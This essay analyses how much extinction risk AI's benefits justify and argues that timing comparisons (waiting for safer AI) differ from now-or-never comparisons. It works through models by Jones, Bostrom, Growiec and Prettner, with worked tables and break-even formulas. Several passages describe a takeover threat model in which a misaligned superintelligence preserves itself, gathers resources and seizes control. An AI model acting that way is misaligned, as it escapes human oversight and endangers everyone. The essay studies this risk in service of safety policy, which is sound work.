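# Comparing the total benefits of AI with the benefits of getting AI sooner

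## Whether to build AI and when to build it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very large benefits, but it could also cause human extinction. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction the benefits would justify. Many of these calculations compare only two options, building advanced AI at once and never building it. One objection is that they leave out a third option, building it later. If slowing down mostly postpones the benefits, then the only loss is the advantage of having them early, and that loss should be weighed against any reduction in risk from the extra time.

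### The hopes and the danger

Hopes for AI centre on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), expects it to cure all diseases, restore old people's youthful health and help the world avoid wars and engineered pandemics. Without it, he writes, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), thinks AI could raise living standards more than electricity or the internet did.

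Häggström (2025) makes the case for extinction risk in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He argues that people can build a machine vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and may do so before long. Unless its developers align its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. The danger does not depend on malice, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Estimates of the risk differ enormously. Häggström puts it well into double-digit percentages. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a view that puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book MacAskill was discussing, regard disaster as almost certain. Here, "catastrophe risk" means the probability that launching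 advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends what is valued in some other way.

### Two ways to set up the choice

In the comments under Katja Grace's essay *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman observed that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that shares human aims, while others find such a gamble insane. Logan Riggs replied that most people could also wait a year for the same good future at better odds, though a terminally ill patient may have to choose between a gamble today and nothing. Riggs reasoned that because about 1% of people die each year, someone who cares equally about everyone now alive should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

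Kaufman's gamble is a now-or-never comparison, in which the only options are building advanced AI now and never building it. The relevant benefit is the total benefit, which is the difference in value between a future with successful advanced AI and a future without it. Riggs's reply is a timing comparison, which adds the option of building later at a lower risk. The relevant benefit is then the value of earlier arrival, which is the part of the total benefit that people lose if successful AI comes later instead of now.

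People who set a threshold for acceptable risk are usually answering the now-or-never question. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls such a threshold the "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, meaning that he would not consider a lower probability of extinction a good enough reason to halt AI. Aaronson's reason, according to Häggström, is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. This is a reason to have AI at some point, but it doesn't settle whether to spend a year reducing a 2% risk first.

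Häggström's opening example is about timing. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers weigh that risk against the five minutes rather than the full value of reaching their destination, because they will get there anyway if they wait. Häggström then says that five minutes is insignificant beside the total good a new AI model might do. But when the choice is between releasing the model now and releasing it later, the five minutes correspond to the extra good from releasing it now, which may be much less than the total.

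Medical decisions are a closer parallel, because delaying treatment can do serious harm. Bostrom rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. A better surgeon may become available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first. Whether to operate at all and whether to operate this month are separate questions, so a patient can sensibly decide to have the operation but wait.

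### The objection, step by step

The objection to the now-or-never comparison runs as follows.

1. Slowing AI down postpones its benefits and does not cancel them.
2. The cost of slowing down is therefore only the value of earlier arrival.
3. Waiting lowers the catastrophe risk.
4. Anyone deciding whether to slow down should therefore weigh the value of earlier arrival against the risk that waiting removes.

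This grants the optimists everything they hope for from AI. Many people who favour a slowdown hope for the same things. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, proposes slowing down to "steer successfully around the shoals of extinction and out to utopia". Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

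The argument depends mostly on its second step. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, an essay in favour of a pause, quotes a common complaint that supporters of a pause are "not factoring in all the benefits of good AI". If the first step is right, this complaint overstates what a pause would sacrifice, because it counts all the benefits of AI as lost when a pause would only delay them.

The third step is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. The usual argument for it is that researchers would use the time to learn how to specify what people want from an AI system and how to check that the system will do it. It is much harder to say how much progress they would make in a year.

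### A worked example

In this made-up example, a future with successful AI is worth 100, a future in which nobody ever builds it is worth 5, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Two more years of safety work would reduce that risk to 15%, so the rate of safety progress (the fraction by which a year of waiting reduces the catastrophe risk) is about 13%. The delay would also reduce the value of successful AI by 2%. That 2% must include everything people lose by waiting, including the background risk, which is the chance of dying, or of a global catastrophe, from causes other than advanced AI in the meantime.

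| Option | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Wait two years | 85% | 98 | 83.3 |
| Never build | – | – | 5 |

If the only alternative is never launching, launching now is worthwhile as long as 100 × (1 − risk) exceeds 5, which is true of any risk below 95%. A risk of 20% is far below that limit. But launching now is still the wrong choice, because waiting is worth 3.3 more on average. Waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 4.9, or 5% of a prize of 98. The delay loses 2 units in the 80% of cases where an immediate launch would have succeeded, or 1.6 on average.

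Published calculations that leave out the option of waiting differ widely in how much risk they justify. Bostrom begins with one in which launching AI lengthens people's lives on average at any risk below about 97%, then turns to models that allow waiting. Under one set of assumptions, Jones's simplest model justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth. Under the others he tries, it justifies a chance of 4% or less, and in some cases it implies stopping AI at once. In the example here, the 95% threshold is the right one for deciding whether AI at 20% risk is better than no AI, but it has no bearing on whether to launch this year.

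A timing comparison does not always favour waiting. If two years of work reduced the risk from 20% to only 19%, waiting would be worth 79.4, slightly less than launching now. The two options are equal when the risk after two years is about 18.4%, which gives a break-even rate of roughly 0.8 percentage points of risk removed per year of delay. When the initial risk is low, a delay can remove little. At an initial risk of 2%, even a two-year delay that eliminated the risk would only match launching now, since a certain 98 is worth the same as a 98% chance of 100.

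Some calculations also use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they give less weight to later benefits, and this can change the answer. At 3% a year, benefits two years away lose almost another 6% of their value. The value of waiting in the example then falls from 83.3 to about 78.5, below the 80 from launching now. The discount rate can therefore matter more here than a tenfold increase in what AI is worth.

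### Why the size of the prize nearly cancels

Write V for the value of success, p₀ for the risk now, p₁ for the risk after the delay, and c for the fraction of the prize that the delay costs. Launching now is worth (1 − p₀)V. Waiting is worth (1 − p₁)(1 − c)V. V appears in both, so it drops out, and waiting is better whenever

(1 − p₁)(1 − c) > 1 − p₀.

A larger prize makes each year of delay more expensive. It also makes each point of safety more valuable, in the same proportion. Here is the example again with prizes of different sizes and everything else unchanged:

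| Value of success | Launch now | Wait two years | Never build | Now-or-never threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.33 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 83.3 | 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 833 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,330 | 5 | 99.95% |

The risk threshold approaches 100% as the estimated benefits of AI grow, so a high enough estimate can justify almost any gamble if the alternative is never building it. Waiting has the same advantage of about 4% over launching now in every row.

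The cancellation is only approximate, partly because people also benefit from the ordinary years they live while waiting, and launching AI puts those years at risk. Those years matter a good deal when the benefit from AI is small, but little when it is very large. This is why, in Bostrom's models, a better life after AI shortens the best delay at first, but further improvements have little effect. He writes that the effect "saturates", and that making life 10,000 times better would change the best delay little more than a modest improvement would. In his models, no improvement, however large, makes an immediate launch best in every case.

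The choice also depends on how bad failure would be. If a failed launch were as bad as success is good (−100 instead of 0), launching now would be worth 60 and waiting 68.3, so the case for waiting would be stronger. A commenter on *Pausing AI is positive expected value* doubted that a universe run by AI with alien aims would be worth nothing. If such a future had real value, the case for waiting would be weaker, because there would be less to gain from avoiding it.

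The essay itself makes the timing comparison on a much larger scale. It gives AI a 50% chance of going well if superintelligence arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100. It values success at 10²⁶ dollars and the harm to people who die or suffer during the 66-year delay at 10²⁴ dollars. The expected value is then about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for launching early and about 7 × 10²⁵ dollars for waiting. The essay is right that success could be worth far more without changing the decision. The result depends on the assumption that 66 years of delay cost only 1% of the value of success.

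That assumption is plausible on an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may exist later, because 66 years are a small part of a future that could be very long. It fails on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Most people alive today would be dead by 2100, so a 70% chance of benefits arriving then is worth little to them. Because the delay loses so much of the benefit on this view, launching in 2034 is better given the same probabilities. The size of the benefits therefore matters much less than the fraction lost to delay, which depends heavily on whose interests count.

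### Where the argument can fail

Waiting may not reduce the risk. Researchers may have trouble making progress before they have the dangerous systems to study, or they may run out of good ideas. If the risk in the example stays at 20%, waiting is worth 78.4 and launching now is better. If no amount of waiting helps, the now-or-never comparison is the right one. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contain only "launch asap" and "never" in the rows with no safety progress. A pause could even make matters worse. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead once it ends.

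Other developers may build AI even if one company waits. Suppose a careful company waits two years and a rival launches today at the same 20% risk. The expected benefit is 80, the same as if the careful company had launched today, so its waiting achieves nothing. If the rival is more careless and runs a 30% risk, the expected benefit is 70.

A pause might never end. The result would then be permanent relinquishment, worth 5 in the example, and the calculation would again have to include the total benefit of AI. Some other disaster could also strike before AI arrives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of deploying AI against the protection it would give from such disasters, and concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

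At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay and never receive the benefits. A loss that averages 2% over everyone may be a total loss for one person in fifty. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Grace's essay, asked how bad it would be to delay medical technologies that would otherwise have saved "our aging parents". He thought people who agreed on every factual prediction could still answer differently.

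## Calculations that compare AI with no AI at all

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. He circulated the paper in 2023, and a journal published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. He uses two models. In both, an imaginary social planner makes the decision, aiming to maximize the population's total well-being.

### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

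In the first model, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T, to use AI. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.10T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). Jones admits that he made up the 1% for illustration. He chose 10% growth, five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

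The best T depends on how much people value staying alive compared with consuming more. Jones measures this with v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A typical American value for a year of life is $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI brings a gain of 0.10 and a 1% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of 0.01 × v. The planner therefore keeps using AI until v reaches 10.

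As people get richer, v rises, because extra money matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, and v rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is about 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

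If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit however much people consume, and consumption has to rise by only 57% before v reaches 10. The planner uses AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the planner uses AI for 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of AI brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.10, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ.

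In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones calls the one-in-three result surprising and cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. That caution seems right, because doubling an invented number in his model changes the answer from 40 years to none. He adds that people will disagree about the gamble even if they agree about the odds. An extra thousand dollars is worth more to the poor, so they may be more willing to take the risk, and the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

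The 40 years, T, represent the amount of AI that society uses rather than a timetable. To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which people live at the new level of consumption for ever. The planner can choose to use less AI at the same risk per unit, but cannot make AI safer before using it.

### A single gamble

In the second model the planner decides once. If the planner launches AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise people get faster growth for ever and perhaps longer lives as well. Let U(AI) be the total well-being in a future with successful AI and U(no AI) the total in a future without it, with later years discounted in both. Launching is better if (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The highest risk worth accepting is therefore

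δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

In other words, the cut-off is the total benefit of AI as a share of what a future with successful AI is worth.

Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, and that 1% of people die each year. In his equations, when γ is 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, in units where well-being cannot exceed 7 a year. The total benefit of AI is therefore 16.7, and the cut-off δ* is 16.7 / 341.7, or 4.9%. The cut-off is 35% when γ is just above 1, and 1.9% when γ is 3.

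Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the cut-off for γ = 2 would only rise from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the most utility they can get from consumption. The cut-off rises much further, to 29%, if AI also halves mortality, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. Each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before, so these gains don't have diminishing returns.

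Jones then gives future generations almost the same weight as the present one. If AI only raises consumption, the cut-off, meaning the highest extinction risk the planner would accept, falls because there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, the benefit of longer lives raises the cut-off above 90%.

### The alternative is never

U(no AI) is the total utility of an infinite future in which consumption grows by 2% a year, 1% of people die each year, and nobody ever builds advanced AI. The 90% result depends heavily on that last assumption. When later years count almost fully, halving mortality forever is worth an enormous amount, and the formula treats all of that value as lost unless the planner launches today.

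Suppose the planner could instead have ten more years of ordinary life and then launch AI with no risk. Jones doesn't consider this option, but his equations and figures are enough to calculate the last column below.

| What AI brings | γ | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is safe AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | 6.4% |
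| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 2 | 29% | 5.8% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality, with very little discounting | 2 | 91% | 4.9% |

In the second row, a ten-year delay reduces the total benefit of 16.7 units by 5.5, which is the value of getting AI ten years earlier. In the last row, the planner would accept a 91% risk if the alternative were never having AI, but only a 4.9% risk if the alternative were waiting ten years for it. The figures in the last column are based on AI being perfectly safe after the delay, which is the assumption most favourable to waiting. They would all be higher if some risk remained.

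Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that safety work may lower the risk, in which case it may be best to delay using AI. Once the risk can't be lowered any further, he writes, "calculations like those in this paper apply". On this reading, his cut-offs are for a decision made after the safety work is done. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to allow pauses. Jones's slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a later paper of his on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

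In his conclusion, he also cautions that the planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse and would want lower cut-offs.

### Years of life instead of income

Bostrom reaches his figure of 97% with a formula of the same shape, but he counts years of life and leaves consumption out. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching AI kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens the average life when

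(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any x below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk is lower if AI does less for health. If AI only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom's general formula also accounts for quality of life. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

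Much of the gap between Bostrom and Jones comes from how they treat distant years. Bostrom's simple model gives the 1,400th year as much weight as the first, while Jones discounts later years. If AI cut mortality to 0.07% in Jones's second model, the cut-off for γ = 2 would be about 50%. This is far above 4.9%, but it is still far below 97% because of this discounting and because Jones starts from a life expectancy of 100.

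In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is a fair point about never building AI, since everyone now alive would eventually die of something else. It is a weaker argument against waiting, because about 96% of the people now alive would still be alive after a five-year delay.

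### A much stricter limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares total welfare with and without transformative AI, defined as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. It finds that society should accept almost no risk of human extinction from AI. The "p(doom)" in the title is common shorthand for the probability of that outcome.

In their account, explosive growth is possible only if AI also takes over the important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow everything down. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In their main case, a takeover by AI that shares human goals raises this to 30%. A takeover by AI with other goals kills everyone. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, they conclude that society should build AI that would take over only if the risk of immediate extinction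 is below 0.28%.

As in Jones's models, the result depends heavily on γ. The highest extinction risk worth taking is 45% with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and about 0.001% with γ at 2. With γ at 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking.

Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that is safe at first and turns dangerous later. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger instead kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never build transformative AI.

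The 0.28% owes a great deal to the value that they place on being alive. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give a life at that minimum the same value as being dead. The limits that they report correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses 6. If they had used 6 and kept their other assumptions, the limit would have been about 16%. So their number is a poor guide to how much risk people would accept in exchange for growth, unless people really do value their lives that highly. (The difference is much smaller with logarithmic utility, where a year of life comes to about 11 years of consumption.)

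They acknowledge other limitations. Their framework can't identify the best rate of growth after AI arrives, or handle growth that speeds up and slows down. It uses a single number for both people's dislike of risk and their willingness to move consumption between years, although these could differ. It also keeps the discount rate fixed, but longer lives might make people more patient.

They do allow the planner to reduce the danger by giving up consumption. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The same planner would also wait up to about eight years for perfectly safe AI rather than launch at a 10% risk, yet would accept a 45% risk if the alternative were never to have AI. They want researchers to solve the problem of aligning AI before any takeover happens.

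### The same comparison in public debate

People outside economics often make the comparison without a model. In his blog post *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson confessed that his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, "might be as high as 0.02". His examples ranged from the quantum theory of gravity to the nature of consciousness. He didn't ask what risk he would accept to have the answers in 2030 instead of 2040.

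His list of prizes included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. Benefits that people already have from today's AI are no longer a reason to gamble on more powerful systems, so the total benefit still at stake is a little smaller than it was in 2023.

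A few weeks after his first post, Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he was "in favor right now of proceeding with AI research", though with "extreme caution". He compared the chances of these two outcomes without saying when either might happen. He put the risk of catastrophe from all causes, including nuclear war, far above 2% for the coming century. But even a 20% risk over a century averages only about 0.2% a year, so a short delay in AI would add little risk.

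Extreme caution could include going slowly, and Aaronson has since said so more directly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to do better at "pacing AI progress".

Elon Musk has accepted a much higher risk. According to The News International, he put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and thought that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. He did not explain how he reached that conclusion. Several of the calculations above would support it if the only alternative were a world without AI. But they don't show whether to accept a 20% risk this year if it might be 10% in a few years.

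### When these calculations are the right ones

Jones's δ* is the right limit if waiting can't make AI safer, or if a government could stop AI only through a ban it expects to last forever. In both cases, the choice is between AI and no AI at all.

The limit is useful even when waiting is possible, because never building AI is always an option and a launch can't be the best choice unless it is better than that. Under a model's assumptions, its δ* is therefore the most risk worth taking. The option of waiting can lower that limit but can't raise it.

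In Jones's case with γ = 2 and half the mortality, δ* is 29%. If the catastrophe risk today is 40%, the planner should not launch today, and there is no need to estimate the losses from a delay. If the risk is 20%, launching now is better than never having AI, but waiting ten years would be better still if that made AI safe, because the highest risk worth taking to avoid that wait is 5.8%. If the risk is 3%, launching now is better than either waiting ten years or never having AI.

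A low cut-off can therefore be more useful than a high one for deciding whether to launch now. Someone who accepts Jones's cut-off of 4.9% and shares Häggström's double-digit estimate of the risk already has enough reason not to launch now. Bostrom's cut-off of 97% rules out launching only for people who think the risk is even higher, so almost everyone who accepts it still has to decide when to launch.

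## What a year of delay costs

If AI arrives a year late, the people who die during that year never get its benefits. Everyone else gets them a year later, and has to survive any wars or pandemics in the meantime. But people would still benefit from today's AI and ordinary medical research during that year, so it is easy to overestimate the loss from delay.

### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. Barring a global disaster, a year's delay could lead to at most this many deaths, and only if AI would have stopped every death from the day it arrived. Bostrom assumes that people would still have a 0.07% risk of dying each year, which lowers the number to about 56 million. If AI only halved the death rate, the number would be 31 million.

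Even a superintelligence might need years to test its treatments and get them to everyone. The harm from a delayed launch would then come later, but it would not be much smaller. If cures took ten years to arrive after launch, launching a year from now instead of today would mean they arrived in eleven years, and the people who died in the eleventh year would miss them.

The death rate in Bostrom's timing models is more than three times the real one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and the same risk of dying in every year before AI arrives, which implies a yearly risk of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Real risks start low and rise with age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though only 0.75% of them die this year. For a delay of a year or two, 0.75% is the better figure, and using 2.5% makes the best delay look shorter than it is. Over several decades, the death rate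 among people now alive would rise past 2.5% as they grow old.

The cost of delay also varies widely around the average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk that Bostrom expects AI to bring, so a year's delay adds nothing to their chance of dying. Someone with advanced cancer may die during that year and miss the benefits entirely. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so they too should prefer an earlier date. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects this to be roughly offset by the many young people who would accept an earlier one for their parents and grandparents.

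In the comments under Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Jono suggested cryonics as another way to protect people who would die before AI arrives. Cryonics means freezing the body in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Barnett replied that he could never persuade everyone on Earth to sign up, and that growing old and sick would still be bad for people who were later revived. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thought cryonics made little difference to the overall case. It would greatly reduce the harm from a delay only if it worked and most dying people used it.

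### The first years of a better life

People who survive the delay lose the difference between a year with advanced AI and a year without it. Suppose income grows by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it. The table gives income as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | AI arrives now | AI arrives a year late | AI never arrives | Share of the total benefit lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
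| 1 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 1.22 | 14% |
| 30 | 17.45 | 16.18 | 1.81 | 8% |

After 30 years, the total benefit of AI is 15.64 times today's income (17.45 minus 1.81). The benefit of getting AI a year earlier is 1.27 times today's income (17.45 minus 16.18). Claiming that a one-year pause would cost the world a seventeenfold rise in income therefore overstates the loss more than tenfold.

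The delay still makes income about 7% lower in every later year, because one year of 2% growth has replaced a year of 10% growth. People with less time left to live also lose a larger share of the benefit, from a small part for a child to all of it for someone who lives for one more year.

Measured in well-being, the loss after 30 years is even smaller, because people who are already 16 times richer gain little from being 17 times richer. With logarithmic utility, the delay reduces the total gain in well-being at that point by about 3%. If γ (which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value) is 2, the reduction is less than 1%.

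Jones's second model lets us compare this loss with a risk of extinction. With γ at 2, his equations imply that a planner would accept a 0.19% risk of extinction to avoid waiting a year for perfectly safe AI, if AI only raises growth. The figure rises to 0.64% if AI also halves mortality. So most of the loss from a delay in his model comes from deaths that AI would have prevented, even with 10% growth.

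In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people who survive a year of delay lose nothing. Life after AI is longer in the model but no better, and it lasts another 1,400 years on average whenever it begins, so for survivors the delay only adds an ordinary year before it. If life after AI were twice as good, each survivor would lose half the value of one of those 1,400 years.

### Other dangers in the meantime

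A longer delay also leaves more time for something else to destroy civilisation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* includes an example with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Over a year's delay, this risk would add the equivalent of about 8 million deaths to the 62 million from ordinary causes. Current death rates don't include this risk because such a disaster has never happened.

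The extra risk counts against delay only if AI would remove it, and its size depends on when the delay happens. Bostrom warns that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, could help more people make biological weapons, or could raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than to fall. The expected harm from a long pause at that stage is therefore greater than it would be at ordinary death rates. A pause that began before anyone had such systems would postpone the new dangers along with the benefits.

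### What a delay does not postpone

People could keep using existing AI during a halt to more powerful AI. The pause Greenblatt proposed in a comment on Grace's essay would stop or slow only the growth of general capability, while companies kept finding uses for existing systems. If those uses raised growth during the year of delay from 2% to 4%, income after 30 years would be 16.50 times today's instead of 16.18 times, and the delay would cost a quarter less.

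Medical research would continue during a delay and could make waiting less deadly. Bostrom supposes people become confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. The first five years of a delay would be as deadly as they are now, but the next 45 together would be only as deadly as four and a half years are today. A 50-year delay would then harm most people less than a ten-year delay would now.

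He doubts that AI just short of AGI could bring such a change quickly, since new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. It might happen if AGI is still several decades away. Superintelligence could then prevent fewer deaths, so both its total benefit and the loss from waiting for it would be smaller.

Governments and companies could also fund longevity research directly. In a discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post from Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, MIRI, one commenter wanted to spend the AI industry's research money on longevity instead. The commenter estimated that AI research received about $200 billion a year and longevity research less than $10 billion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that the money would still do more for longevity if it went to AI, because humanity is bad at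 turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither offered much evidence. But if the commenter is even partly right, a pause that moved money into medicine would prevent some of the deaths it would otherwise cause.

### The break-even rate

These costs determine how much risk a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile for people now alive. Let d be the fraction of people who die during the year, p₀ the catastrophe risk now, p₁ the risk a year later, and L the average number of years that people live after a successful launch. Launching now gives each person (1 − p₀)L years on average. Waiting gives everyone about one ordinary year, and then (1 − d)(1 − p₁)L years. The two are equal when

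p₀ − p₁ ≈ d(1 − p₀) − 1/L.

With a death rate of 0.75%, a catastrophe risk of 20% and Bostrom's 1,400 years, the right-hand side is 0.60 − 0.07, or 0.53 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it lowers it only to 19.7%.

The break-even rate is below the death rate for two reasons. A launch might fail, so getting AI a year earlier would save only some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay. The delay also guarantees most people one more year of ordinary life, which a failed launch would take away. Both effects grow as the risk of catastrophe rises. The table shows the break-even rate in percentage points a year, first with every year of life counting equally, and then with a 3% discount rate and a life after AI that is twice as good as life now.

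| Catastrophe risk now | Longer life, no discounting | Longer life, twice as good, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0 |

Discounting makes a large difference because it shrinks the value of distant centuries. The next few years then make up much more of the total benefit, and a delay replaces one of them with an ordinary year. If life after AI were ten times as good as now, the break-even rate at a 20% risk would rise further, to 2.7 points. If life were no better than now, the rate would be about zero, since people who discount have little reason to want AI sooner for the sake of extra centuries of ordinary life. So "somewhat under one percentage point" is a fair summary for people who value distant years as much as near ones, but the break-even rate is higher for people who discount the future and expect life to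 become much better.

A background risk of 0.1% a year would add a little less than 0.1 points to any of these rates. Quality of life makes little difference without discounting. Doubling it raises the rate at a 20% risk from 0.53 to only 0.57 points.

The formula also limits how long people should wait when the risk is already low. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at about 4%. Even if a delay removed that risk completely, it would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it lasted less than about six years.

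### The dispute over a 1% rule

Riggs's rule, that a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than one percentage point of risk, is a rougher version of the same calculation. Riggs rounded the death rate up to 1% and left out the chance that the launch fails. In the comments under Grace's essay, Michael Dickens objected that the rule holds only for people who don't care about anyone not yet born. Riggs agreed, adding that caring about them would drastically lower the required reduction. Riggs also thought that people who care mainly about their own young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or possibly 0.02, because young children are so unlikely to die in any given year.

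In the discussion of MIRI's post, Habryka argued that people who consistently followed a 1% rule would probably cause human extinction within a century, because they would accept at least a 1% chance of death each year in exchange for faster AI. His arithmetic is right if they take a new 1% risk every year. The chance of extinction within 100 years would then be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Another commenter replied that someone who wants people now alive to live for 1,000 years would not take this risk again every year. On this view, humanity takes the risk of launching superintelligence once. If the launch succeeds, few other choices will trade human control of the future against longer lives, so the risk doesn't accumulate each year. The rule measures how much risk is worth accepting to change the date of that one launch by a year.

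The reply is correct if there is one dangerous launch. Bostrom uses a single launch date to keep his models simple, but he acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments. If companies released a more powerful system every year and each release brought a new 1% risk of extinction, Habryka's 63% would be correct.

His charge also partly applies to a single launch. Suppose that the catastrophe risk is 60% today and falls by 0.9 percentage points a year. Someone who waits only if each year cuts the risk by a full point would launch at once, although 67 years of work would remove the danger. This is almost as bad as the century of gambling. The required rate should vary with the level of risk. At a 60% risk, the break-even rate for people now alive is only about 0.23 points a year, so they should wait until the risk is much lower or they are so old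 that they would lose more from another year of delay.

Habryka wrote that if AGI were more than 50 years away, most people now alive would die of old age first, so someone who cared only about them should probably rush towards it even at a risk of nearly 50%. He doesn't hold this view himself, because he also cares about future people.

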